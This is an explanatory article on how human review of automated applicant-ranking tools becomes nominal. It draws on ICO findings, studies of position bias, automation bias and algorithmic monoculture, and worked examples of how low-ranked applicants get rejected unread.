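# Nominal human oversight of automated hiring and candidate ranking

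## Applicant ranking and the two kinds of human oversight

Applicant ranking software orders job applicants by their estimated suitability. Employers use the order to choose whom to interview, and most maintain that a person still makes the decisions. This reviewer, a recruiter or hiring manager, is responsible for human oversight, which means checking the software's output. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer considers the applicant's case and can change the result before it takes effect. It is nominal when the review is part of the official process but has no effect on the outcome for some or all applicants.

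### One application, from form to email

In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on automated recruitment. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose one applicant is a recent graduate with little work experience.

Her form goes into the company's applicant tracking system, the software an employer uses to receive, sort and answer applications. The form opens with knockout questions, which are yes-or-no questions about fixed requirements such as the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application. She passes, and the company sends her an online assessment of the personality traits it wants for the role. Software turns her answers into a fit score, a number or colour band rating her suitability for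 the job.

The ICO's example stops at the assessment, but the process might continue as follows. The system ranks everyone by fit score, and a recruiter works down the list, inviting people to interview until the slots are full. The recruiter probably reads the graduate's answers if she ranks 150th, but if she ranks 6,000th, the recruiter may never open her file and may reject it in bulk with several thousand others. She then gets a polite rejection email with the recruiter's name at the bottom. The rank at which the recruiter stopped reading has acted as a cut-off, the score or rank below which applicants do not go forward, even if nobody at the company set one. The people below it are the low-ranked applicants.

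### What goes into a fit score

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Ranking happens mostly at the screening stage, though some tools also score interviews. The employers who spoke to the ICO used tools to assess CVs and written applications, games and psychometric tests, and written answers or interview transcripts. Some tools also evaluated the language, tone and content of recorded speech to predict an applicant's personality type. The ICO came across no employer using biometric data, for instance to detect emotions on video. HireVue, a large vendor of video interviews, had already stopped video-based scoring in 2021, and Mujtaba and Mahapatra report that it cited a lack of transparency as a main reason.

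The simplest way to produce a score is by rule. The employer picks some features, gives each a weight, and the software adds them up. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the 2026 report, describes fit scores in roughly these terms: the recruiter sets weights for features that suit the role, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and an algorithm profiles each applicant accordingly. A made-up formula might be:

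score = 0.5 × skills test + 0.3 × written answers + 0.2 × adaptability

An applicant who scores 80, 60 and 40 on the three parts gets 40 + 18 + 8 = 66. If the recruiter had put 0.2 on the skills test and 0.5 on adaptability, the same applicant would get 16 + 18 + 20 = 54. In a pool of thousands, those twelve points could move her down many places.

A learned model gets its weights from data instead. Developers give it records of past applicants and an outcome for each, such as whether the company hired them, and the training procedure finds the combination of features that best predicts that outcome. A new applicant's score estimates how likely she is to have the same outcome, so the choice of outcome is very important. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of predicted length of stay, a seemingly reasonable criterion that would count against women wherever past records show shorter tenure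 for them. The best-known case they discuss is Amazon's experimental résumé tool, which the company dropped in 2017. It gave lower scores to women's résumés because women were scarce in the training data. Amazon had not supplied gender as a feature, but the model could infer it from details such as the name of an all-female college.

An employer or vendor can also grade applicants with a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They give the model the job description, the criteria in ordinary words and the text of the application, and ask for a grade. They don't need records of past hires. The model can also write a paragraph of reasons for the grade, which a reviewer may find persuasive, but those reasons may not accurately describe how the model produced the grade.

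### Scoring, ranking, filtering and rejecting

One product often performs all four of these operations, so they are easy to confuse. Scoring assigns a value to a single applicant. Ranking compares applicants with each other, so a score of 66 might be 10th in a weak pool and 3,000th in a strong one, and an applicant's rank can fall overnight because other people applied. Filtering hides some applicants from the reviewer, as when a recruiter sets the screen to show only "green" candidates. The hidden applicants are still in the system and nobody has formally turned them down, whereas rejecting an applicant ends the application.

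Knockout questions also filter applicants, but without scoring them. The ICO does not regard the outcome as a "decision" in the data protection sense, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person.

The difference between filtering and rejecting matters because a person can be in charge of the last step and still never see most of the people it affects. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes such a process in seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst studies the vacancy and chooses search keywords, and the platform runs the search and returns a filtered set of profiles. The analyst then reviews those profiles, makes a pre-selection and sends it to the employer. The analyst is involved both before and after the search, but can only review the profiles it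 returned, which exclude any jobseeker whose profile lacked the right keyword. The agency also had no formal protocol for the final review and kept no record of the analyst's reasons, so an auditor cannot reconstruct why anyone was selected or left out.

### Why employers use these tools

The reason employers give most readily for using these tools is the number of applications. The ICO found the tools mainly in jobs that traditionally draw many applicants and in graduate or early-career schemes. Early-career schemes also have another reason to use them, because applicants of 21 tend to have similar, short CVs. The company with 10,000 applications believed that its assessment let recruiters fairly judge people who had no relevant experience.

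Automation also offers speed and consistency. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the executive summary of the same report, accepts that the tools let employers process large numbers of applications "consistently and quickly". A recruiter may judge the same CV differently when she is tired, whereas a fixed formula always gives the same input the same score. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) describes four months that researchers spent with a company's human resources officers, who screened candidates in Taleo, Oracle's applicant tracking system. Screening there was time-consuming, repetitive and prone to human error. These are reasons to automate it, but the company ruled out full automation because the work was also sensitive and high-risk. Many employers are in the same position, and having software rank candidates while a person clicks to approve them looks like a way to reduce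 the work and the errors without full automation.

Employers also hope that automation will reduce arbitrary human bias. Members of the public surveyed by the ICO accepted that it can make decisions fairer and more consistent, and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were warier of behavioural assessments, and worried that automation could introduce new biases. The Amazon case suggests that this worry is reasonable. A model applies whatever it has learned to every applicant, so consistency helps only if the scoring is sound.

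Some employers told the ICO of further benefits, including faster hiring, better performance by candidates in the final stages and better staff retention. These employers had volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not study outcomes. Although the claim about speed is easy to believe, the claims about quality are harder to assess because an employer sees how its hires turn out but learns very little about the people it rejected.

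### Meaningful and nominal oversight

The ICO asks whether a person has real influence over the decision before the employer applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In its example of meaningful involvement, a recruiter has a tool's ranking of the candidates but reviews all the scores, profiles and interview responses, considers other material such as CVs, weighs the tool's recommendations and then decides on each person.

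The ICO's example of nominal oversight is a manager whose screen shows each candidate as red, amber or green, with the candidate's answers available alongside. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the result for the reds.

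"Nominal" and "meaningful" describe what the reviewer does, while "decision support" and "solely automated" describe the resulting decision. In decision support, a tool informs a decision that a person actually makes. For example, a hiring manager reads forty applications with the fit scores beside them and interviews someone with a middling score because her cover letter is excellent. In data protection law, a solely automated decision is one without meaningful human involvement. The clearest example is a system that emails a rejection overnight to everyone who scored under 50. The decisions about the red candidates also belong in this category, even though a manager clicked the button.

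An applicant may get only nominal oversight even when the reviewer has formal authority to override the algorithm. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override the category, but heavy workloads, thin training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often kept them from using this power effectively. These advisers did have a jobseeker's case in front of them, so oversight can be nominal even when the reviewer is not facing a long list and leaving the bottom half unread.

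The ICO does not count designing a scoring model as involvement in the decision, because the design work happens long before any particular person applies and cannot alter that person's result. This applies to the hiring managers and psychologists who often help design the model, and to whoever chose the weights in the formula above.

With ranked lists, one reviewer can exercise both kinds of oversight in the same hiring round. A hiring manager weighs a successful applicant's score, profile and answers, while another applicant for the same job gets a rejection that follows directly from a low score. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, call this "selective automation", where a process has adequate human input in general but still automates the decisions about some people.

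A hiring process can have a human in the loop for the 200 top-ranked applicants and not for the other 9,800, so whether there is a human in the loop is a poor question to ask about the process as a whole. The employer's evidence that people make the decisions is also likely to be lopsided, even if the employer is honest. It can produce genuine interview notes, scoring sheets and emails between managers that are all about high-ranked applicants.

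Recruiters with a stack of paper applications also stopped reading when they had enough good candidates, and the applicants at the bottom were no better off than those at the bottom of a ranked list. But their position in the stack did not usually reflect anyone's assessment of them. In a ranked list, the unread applicants are placed by an automated evaluation that no person has checked.

### Where the idea comes from

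European regulators were already worried about sham review when they prepared for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the national data protection authorities, issued draft guidance on automated decisions in 2017 and the final version in 2018. DataIQ's *Industry vows to fight GDPR clampdown on data profiling* reported that the ICO led the work. Under the guidance, a company could not escape the rules by fabricating human involvement. Oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated hiring systems in the UK, pointed out that the guidance did not settle how much oversight was enough.

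The technology policy scholar Ben Wagner (2019) named this problem "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, defining it as the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. He argues that humans are included partly because rules for fully automated decisions do not apply once there is a person in the process, so a company can avoid obligations by adding one.

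Wagner's three cases cover drivers of partly self-driving cars, police officers who search airline passengers on an algorithm's suggestion, and content moderators at Facebook. None is about hiring, but the moderators' case is the closest. They had a few seconds for each item, and an automated threshold, apparently tied to the number of complaints, determined which posts they saw. A post below the threshold got no human review, much like an applicant ranked 6,000th.

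Wagner proposes seven criteria for spotting quasi-automation:

- how much time the person has for the task
- how well qualified the person is for it
- how much liability falls on the person if things go wrong (a lot of liability is a warning sign, since it suggests that the person is there to absorb it)
- how much support the person gets
- how far the person must adapt to the system instead of the reverse
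- whether the person has all the relevant information
- whether the person has the authority to change the decision, and regularly does so

He sets no thresholds. The last criterion is also ambiguous on its own, because a reviewer might rarely disagree with a tool that is rarely wrong. The criteria also describe an operator's job as a whole. A recruiter could meet all seven on the applications she reads and still leave thousands unread.

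In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), first circulated in 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame for a result they had limited control over, and the technology keeps its reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, but early headlines blamed human error. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, although the software had misidentified the pedestrian and Uber's setup had disabled the car's automatic braking.

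The comparison with recruiters holds only in part. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and expects moral crumple zones to form mostly after highly publicised accidents. A rejection email is not that kind of event, and an applicant who never learns that software ranked her has little reason to blame anyone. But the recruiter's name is on the email. If she does complain, the employer can answer that an experienced recruiter made the decision, and the recruiter may then have to defend rejecting an application he never read.

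## How a ranking becomes a rejection

The graduate ranked 6,000th has the same formal status in the applicant tracking system as the applicant ranked first until a person or an automatic rule rejects her. The rejection can happen in at least six ways. A person is formally responsible for it in four of them, but none of the six requires anyone to read her answers first.

### From a low rank to a rejection email

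The most direct way to turn a ranking into a rejection is an automatic pass mark. Someone at the employer or the vendor picks a score in advance, and the software rejects everyone below it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold used by pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model converts each applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1. Scores below 0.5 produce a "do not recommend", which on average applies to 41.8% of applications. The employer formally decides what to do next. Bommasani and colleagues do not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, but they think a rejection very likely followed. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections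 entirely. When rejections are fully automated, the last human judgement is the choice of pass mark, made before the applicant applies.

A recruiter who receives a list sorted by score formally decides about every candidate and can scroll to any point, but she will probably start at the top. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with recruiting experience thought aloud while choosing from ranked lists of ten candidates, and most worked from the top down. Four said that the order or the candidates' demographics would not affect their choice. One of these four insisted on going through every profile, which would be very hard with 10,000 candidates.

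Filters take low-ranked applicants off the screen. Pymetrics showed its recommendations to some clients as red, yellow and green, and to others as five tiers. If a list like that shows only the top band by default, the other applicants are hidden before the recruiter does anything. She is formally responsible for rejecting them but may not know how many there are. Whoever configured the default view, possibly months earlier, shaped the outcome.

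A ranking can also lead to rejection when a recruiter stops reading because she has enough people. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* distinguishes two tasks for a reviewer. In a "best-k" search she wants the k best candidates, so she must look at everyone. In a "good-k" search she wants k candidates who are good enough, and she can stop once she has them. Suppose she has 300 interview slots and half the people near the top of the list are suitable. She will fill the slots after about 600 applications, having considered everyone she chose but no one further down the list. The 601st candidate might be better than most of those she invited, but she has no reason to find out.

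The recruiter then selects all the remaining applicants, whose applications she has not read, and rejects them with one click. The system may record several thousand rejections under her name, although she has seen at most a column of names and scores. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and in some cases they did not intervene at all.

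Finally, the employer can fill the jobs and close the vacancy, and the software then automatically sends a standard email to everyone whose application is still open. The only formal decision is about the vacancy. The employer could truthfully say that it never decided to reject the graduate, because nobody there considered her.

An employer can use several of these in the same round, and each step seems minor to the person taking it. For example, a filter might remove the bottom 4,000 candidates, the recruiter might stop reviewing at 1,200, and a bulk rejection might go to everyone else.

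### How many applications a recruiter can read

The proportion of applicants who get a reader depends on three numbers:

share read = reading time available ÷ (number of applications × minutes per application)

The ICO's illustration has 10,000 applications for 100 roles but gives no reading times, so suppose that reading an application properly takes five minutes. Reading them all would take about 833 hours, or roughly 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. If the company sets aside 100 hours, its recruiters can read 1,200 applications, or 12%, leaving 8,800 unread.

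The company could instead keep to 100 hours and require recruiters to open every file, which would give them 36 seconds for each one. That is probably only enough time to glance at the score and agree with it (the next section covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation). So the formula is informative only if it uses a realistic number of minutes per application.

Whether an employer can realistically have a person read every application depends on how many it receives. Fabris and colleagues, citing a 2021 report, say that corporate vacancies often attract more than 200 applications each. Reading 200 applications at five minutes each takes less than 17 hours, so an employer that leaves some unread at that volume is making a staffing choice, and it could reasonably choose differently. Positions in the pymetrics data from December 2018 to December 2022 received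 2,404 applications on average. Reading that many would take 200 hours per position. Even if the employer discards everyone pymetrics did not recommend, about 1,400 applications remain. Those would take 117 hours to read, so an applicant can pass the automated screen and still not have their application read by a person.

Almost all of these volumes were measured before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model can now tailor a CV and covering letter to a vacancy in minutes, so people probably send more applications. If the time available for reading them stays the same, the share read falls in proportion. If the ICO's company received 20,000 applications and still had 100 hours, it would read 6% of them instead of 12%, unless it halved the time spent on each one or doubled the hours.

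AI-written applications may also change who is at the top of the list. The campaign group Privacy International tried out two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* and found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample, and vendors change their products often. But if the pattern is common, people who write their own applications will be ranked lower in a longer list.

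### Attention falls with rank

A real recruiter's attention fades gradually down the list, whereas the example so far has assumed careful reading down to number 1,200 and none after that. Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose items because they are near the top, regardless of their merit. Researchers first studied it in web search, where people click mostly on the first few results.

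A simple model has the reviewer read the first application and then, after each one, carry on to the next with a fixed probability *q*. The chance that she reads the applicant at rank *r* is:

P(read at rank r) = q^(r − 1)

On a long list, the recruiter reads 1/(1 − *q*) applications on average. To match the 1,200 in the example, *q* must be about 0.99917, so she almost always goes on to the next application. The application ranked 150th then has an 88% chance of being read, the one ranked 1,200th has a 37% chance, and the one ranked 6,000th has a 0.7% chance. Since she only invites applicants whose applications she has read, the chance of an interview is this probability multiplied by the chance that she likes what she reads. Two equally good applicants at ranks 150 and 6,000 therefore have interview chances that differ by a factor of about 130. Fabris and colleagues use a model of the same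 family, in which attention decays exponentially, to measure how visible each group of candidates is.

They also ran an experiment in which 142 people in Europe, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, each shortlisted candidates for ten jobs. The lists had 10 or 20 invented candidates, and participants picked either one or three. The bottom half of the list received 18% of the picks for jobs where the candidates varied a lot in fitness for the job, and 31% where they were similar. If rank had no influence and the candidates were equally good, it would have received half.

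The 18% is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of those lists had the best candidates at or near the top, so a careful reviewer would also have picked mostly from there. The 31% is more convincing because the researchers had designed all the candidates for those jobs to be about equally suitable. Participants still favoured the top half by more than two to one, even though the lists were short enough to read in a few minutes.

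Making participants click to open a candidate's full details, instead of showing the details right away, also lowered the bottom half's share of picks from 27% to 22%. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates made no significant difference. Several recruiters in the interviews assumed that software had sorted the list anyway, which may explain why.

The crowdworkers were not recruiters and had little at stake. Fabris and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional recruiters looked further down ranked lists than ordinary search engine users do. But five of their own 12 interviewees stressed how strongly rank affects who gets a close look. One described a good-k search, saying that the first person who met the requirements would do, especially under time pressure.

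The reviewer may judge candidates far down the list less accurately, even if she reaches them. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* models this by adding an error to her judgement that depends on how long she has been working. She can then evaluate two identical candidates differently because she reads one later, when she is more tired.

Moving candidates up the list does not fully solve the problem either. Fabris and colleagues compared a ranking that favoured European candidates with one that favoured non-European candidates to the same degree. Where position bias was strong, the first ranking gave Europeans a large advantage, with non-Europeans about 41% less likely to reach the shortlist. The second brought the two groups roughly level but did not give non-Europeans an advantage. Where position bias was weak, neither ranking made much difference. A high rank gets an application read,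 but the reviewer's own preferences still affect the decision.

### Why nobody notices the mistakes

In the earlier example, the company reads 1,200 of its 10,000 applications. If 1,000 of the applicants are suitable for the job and the tool puts 600 of them in the top 1,200, then half of the applications the recruiters read are from suitable people, compared with one in ten in the whole pool. This looks excellent to the recruiters, because the tool has made their search five times as productive. But the other 400 suitable people are among the 8,800 whose applications nobody reads. The tool has missed 40% of the people it was supposed to find, and they are wrongly rejected.

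The recruiters can judge from the list how often the tool is right about the people it recommends, but they can learn almost nothing about the others, including how many of them are suitable. If the pool had contained 3,000 suitable people instead of 1,000, and the tool had again put 600 of them in the top 1,200, the list would have looked the same, half suitable and half not, but the tool would have missed 2,400 suitable people. If the pool had contained only 600 suitable people, the tool would have produced the same list and missed none.

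Employers don't learn over time which rejections were mistakes, because they only observe outcomes for people who advance. If someone with a high score interviews badly or leaves after a month, the employer finds out and may come to trust the tool less. If someone with a low score would have been very good, she goes to work somewhere else and the employer never finds out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and a large dataset does not remove it. Bommasani and colleagues had more than four million scored applications but no independent measure of applicant quality, so they could not tell how many of the people pymetrics rejected would have done the job well. To find out, an employer has to read some of the applications it would otherwise have rejected, preferably a random sample.

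Training a hiring model on current employees can preserve an employer's past hiring mistakes. For each client, pymetrics trained its model on at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The employees had all passed the employer's earlier hiring process. If that process tended to reject a certain kind of capable person, the positive examples would include few such people, and the model would have little basis for scoring similar applicants highly.

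The company in the example has 600 suitable people for 100 jobs, so it arguably hasn't lost much. This explains why employers feel little pressure to look for these errors. But the best candidate may be among the 400, and the company finding someone else doesn't help those 400 people.

The 400 are also unlikely to be a random selection of the suitable people. Fabris and colleagues built equally qualified profiles for European and non-European candidates, but the recent migrants among them described their work in less common terms, such as "line operator" where the job description had "factory operative". When raters scored the profiles with names, employers and universities blacked out, these recent migrants averaged 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for non-European long-term residents. The researchers attribute the gap to the wording. The raters were people, but software that matches keywords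 could easily make the same mistake, and would do so consistently.

### When the human decision comes last

In most of the ways a low rank becomes a rejection, an automated stage comes first and a person makes the final decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale call this arrangement "multi-stage profiling". Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and they argue that this rule is hard to apply when a process has several stages. One of their five reasons is selective automation, the problem of the 9,800 applicants with no human in the loop.

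A more basic difficulty is identifying when the decision was made. For the graduate at number 6,000, it could be when the tool scored her, when the recruiter stopped reading, when the bulk click was made or when the vacancy closed. The answer determines which person or company is responsible and whether the decision counts as human or automated. In a later case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, thinks the ruling has added to the confusion.

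It is also unclear which applicants' experience determines whether a decision is significant. The ranking could have kept any of the 10,000 applicants from getting an interview, but it harmed only some of them. The rule covers all of them if potential effects count, but only those who were harmed if the effects must be actual. The employer doesn't know who was harmed until the process is over.

The remaining two reasons concern what happens before a human is involved. First, an early automated stage can rule out an outcome whatever the human does later. A conscientious, well-trained hiring manager who is free to overrule the tool still can't hire someone whose application never reached her. Second, because the law focuses on the final step, people tend to examine that step and neglect the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal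 scholarship, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five problems. She points out that the earlier automated decisions shape the choices available to the person who decides last.

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations. One reason to agree with them is that all hiring narrows the field early. An employer that advertises in only one city, or demands a degree, also excludes people before any manager sees their names, and few people would call that an automated decision about each person excluded. The ICO does not count knockout questions as decisions because they apply a fixed rule without evaluating anyone, and this reasoning suggests where to draw the line. A pass mark of 0.5 is also a fixed rule, but it applies to a score that does evaluate the applicant. That seems like the right distinction, although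 some cases will be hard to classify. In the keyword search at Barcelona's employment agency, for example, a missing word is a fact about a profile, but the agency treats it as a sign of unsuitability.

### Rejected by the same vendor everywhere

An applicant who is rejected by one company can apply to another, which normally limits the damage from any one employer's mistakes. This limits the damage less when employers use the same tool, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

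The tool in the example missed 40% of suitable applicants. If two employers use different tools that each miss 40%, and the tools' mistakes are unrelated, both employers will miss the same 16% of suitable applicants (0.4 × 0.4). With five such employers, all five will miss about 1%. If all five use the same ranking and cut-off, they will all miss the same 40%, so applying to more of them doesn't improve a suitable applicant's chances.

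*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers can lose from this as well. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool, and both can use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. If both use it, the second firm to hire chooses from the remaining candidates using the same ranking, with the same errors. If they judge independently, the second firm may notice someone the first underrated. As a result, the two firms' combined hires can be worse when both use the algorithm, even though it is more accurate. This doesn't always happen, but the conditions for it hold in a wide range of standard models.

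Two employers can make related mistakes even if their software differs. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the pymetrics study, tested different models that share components. When models shared training data, the same individuals were more likely to get bad results from all of them. Results were mixed when the shared component was a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.

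The pymetrics data provide the best evidence from real hiring, because the researchers could follow applicants across 156 employers. Applicants played the games once, and pymetrics reused their results for any other position they applied to within 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some applicants would be rejected from every position by chance. As a rough estimate, if four positions each had a 41.8% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues make a more precise comparison, using each position's own rejection rate. They compare how often one person is rejected from every position she applied to with how often every applicant would be rejected if a different person were picked at random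 for each position. The real rate was higher for every number of applications.

The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found no such excess there. They suggest that repeated rejection may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the invented applicants were not stable individuals with real abilities, and the researchers had to treat separate CVs as the same person if they shared a name and certain other characteristics. With real people, even employers who never shared a tool would often turn down the same applicants, because some are less qualified than others.

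A simulation in the same study addresses part of this objection. The researchers took a random sample of applicants and had pymetrics run 939 of them through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. So none of them were hopeless by the vendor's own standards, and those who had received only rejections had applied to the wrong positions. The researchers then simulated people who applied more widely, but only to positions that attracted similar applicants. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

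The same data show that repeated exclusion can affect groups as well as individuals. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. These rates pass the usual American test, under which a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these. Because the data cover only one vendor and one kind of assessment, and most people in them applied only once, they can't show how often repeated exclusion happens in the wider job market.

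Some theorists are less worried. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market could lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this type. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the outcome improves drastically if firms respond strategically to the shared ranking instead of just following it. Firms that all interview the same top applicants compete to hire them, so a firm that expects this has a reason to interview lower-ranked applicants.

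Both results can be true and the excluded applicants can still have a legitimate complaint. Total welfare barely changes when a job goes to one suitable person instead of another, even if the same person loses every time. A firm can benefit from looking further down the list only if someone there has time to read it.

Each applicant can sensibly respond by applying to more positions, which language models have made much easier. But if everyone went from 10 applications to 25, the ICO's company would receive 25,000 applications instead of 10,000, and its 100 hours of reading would cover less than 5% of them.

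## What reviewers do when they see a score

A person does review the applicants near the top of a ranked list, but usually after seeing their scores. This review can correct the software's mistakes only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the score for good reasons. Several experiments and one large platform study have examined how often reviewers do this, and the results are more mixed than the term "rubber-stamping" suggests.

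### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person saw beforehand. Suppose a recruiter would rate an application 70 out of 100 without seeing a score, but the tool has already given it 40. If she gives the two numbers equal weight, she rates it 55. If she interviews only applicants rated above 60, she rejects this one, even though she read the whole file and would have offered an interview without the score.

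Automation bias can go further than anchoring, in which the score shifts an opinion the recruiter has formed. A recruiter with automation bias may see that the CV contradicts the score and follow the score anyway. The two are hard to tell apart because both move decisions towards the tool's recommendations. An experiment could separate them only by recording reviewers' own ratings before showing them the score, and none of the experiments below did that.

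If a tool judges candidates better than a recruiter does, she'll be more accurate the more she defers to it. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first experiment on how both a model's accuracy and its bias carry over to the people using it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read eight short professional biographies, four from a target occupation and four from one easily confused with it, such as teacher and professor. They had to pick the four from the target occupation. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or coin flips.

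Averaged over six occupations, people working alone found 58% of the right biographies. The neural network alone found 85%, but people using it found only 66%. The word-count model alone found slightly fewer, 83%, but people using it found 72%. People using the coin-flipping model found 57%, almost the same as people working alone. So people followed some of the good advice and mostly ignored the worthless advice, though nobody told them which kind they had.

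Peng and colleagues also measured gender bias as the difference in how often people correctly picked women and men. Some models reduced their users' bias and others increased it. People conformed less to the neural network, which made their choices less accurate but also less biased. The screen looked the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from the recommendations themselves. An employer therefore can't predict how reviewers will treat a tool from its accuracy alone. The task was only loosely like hiring, though, because participants were guessing people's occupations, which have a right answer that judgments of suitability often lack.

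### When the recommendations are biased

A later experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people's choices reproduce a tool's racial preferences. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific and had usable data from 528. In each of four rounds, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the CVs belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and names and club memberships indicated their race. An earlier group of raters had judged the work histories to be of similar quality. The fifth CV was written for a different occupation, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

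The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended some candidates. Its recommendations were even-handed in one round and moderately biased in another. The moderate bias either matched rates found in tests of three real language models or was reversed to favour the other group. In the remaining round, the AI was severely biased, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

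Participants choosing candidates for well-paid jobs picked a White majority 49% of the time, both without AI and with even-handed recommendations. When the AI was moderately biased, favouring White candidates in about 74% of its recommendations, they picked a White majority 75% of the time. Severe bias towards White candidates raised this to 90%, and severe bias against them lowered it to 9%. Results for low-paid jobs were similar, though participants followed severe bias a little less closely.

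The 90% applies only to the third place, because participants had to choose three of four good candidates and each group was certain to get at least one place. If the extra place goes to a White candidate 90% of the time, each White candidate has a 95% chance of selection and each of the others has a 55% chance. That gap is large, but smaller than "90% of the time" suggests. When an employer has 100 places for 10,000 applicants, neither group is guaranteed a place, so the same tendency could produce a wider gap.

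Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how it affected them. Those who called its recommendations poor still changed their choices when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, picking a White majority about 45 percentage points less often than without the AI. People who said the recommendations weren't important to them shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when the severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, a recruiter who sincerely says she ignores the score may be wrong.

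The four main candidates were about equally good, so a participant could use the AI's recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw only one moderately and one severely biased list, which gave her little chance to notice a pattern. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" such bias. The experiment shows that participants didn't, but it does not show how they would do with hundreds of decisions to look back on, or with candidates who clearly differed. The researchers also dropped the 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%) in which participants picked the obviously unqualified candidate, so the results come from rounds in which participants were more attentive.

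Participants who took an implicit association test before screening any CVs made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped than those of participants who took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies might include such tests in hiring training, but the evidence for doing so is weak. None of the direct comparisons between the two groups reached statistical significance, and participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

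### Professionals who neither followed nor corrected the tool

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a "generic" AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

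Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the discriminatory one, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. Their choices were less biased by gender when the fair AI advised them, but still reflected their own prejudices.

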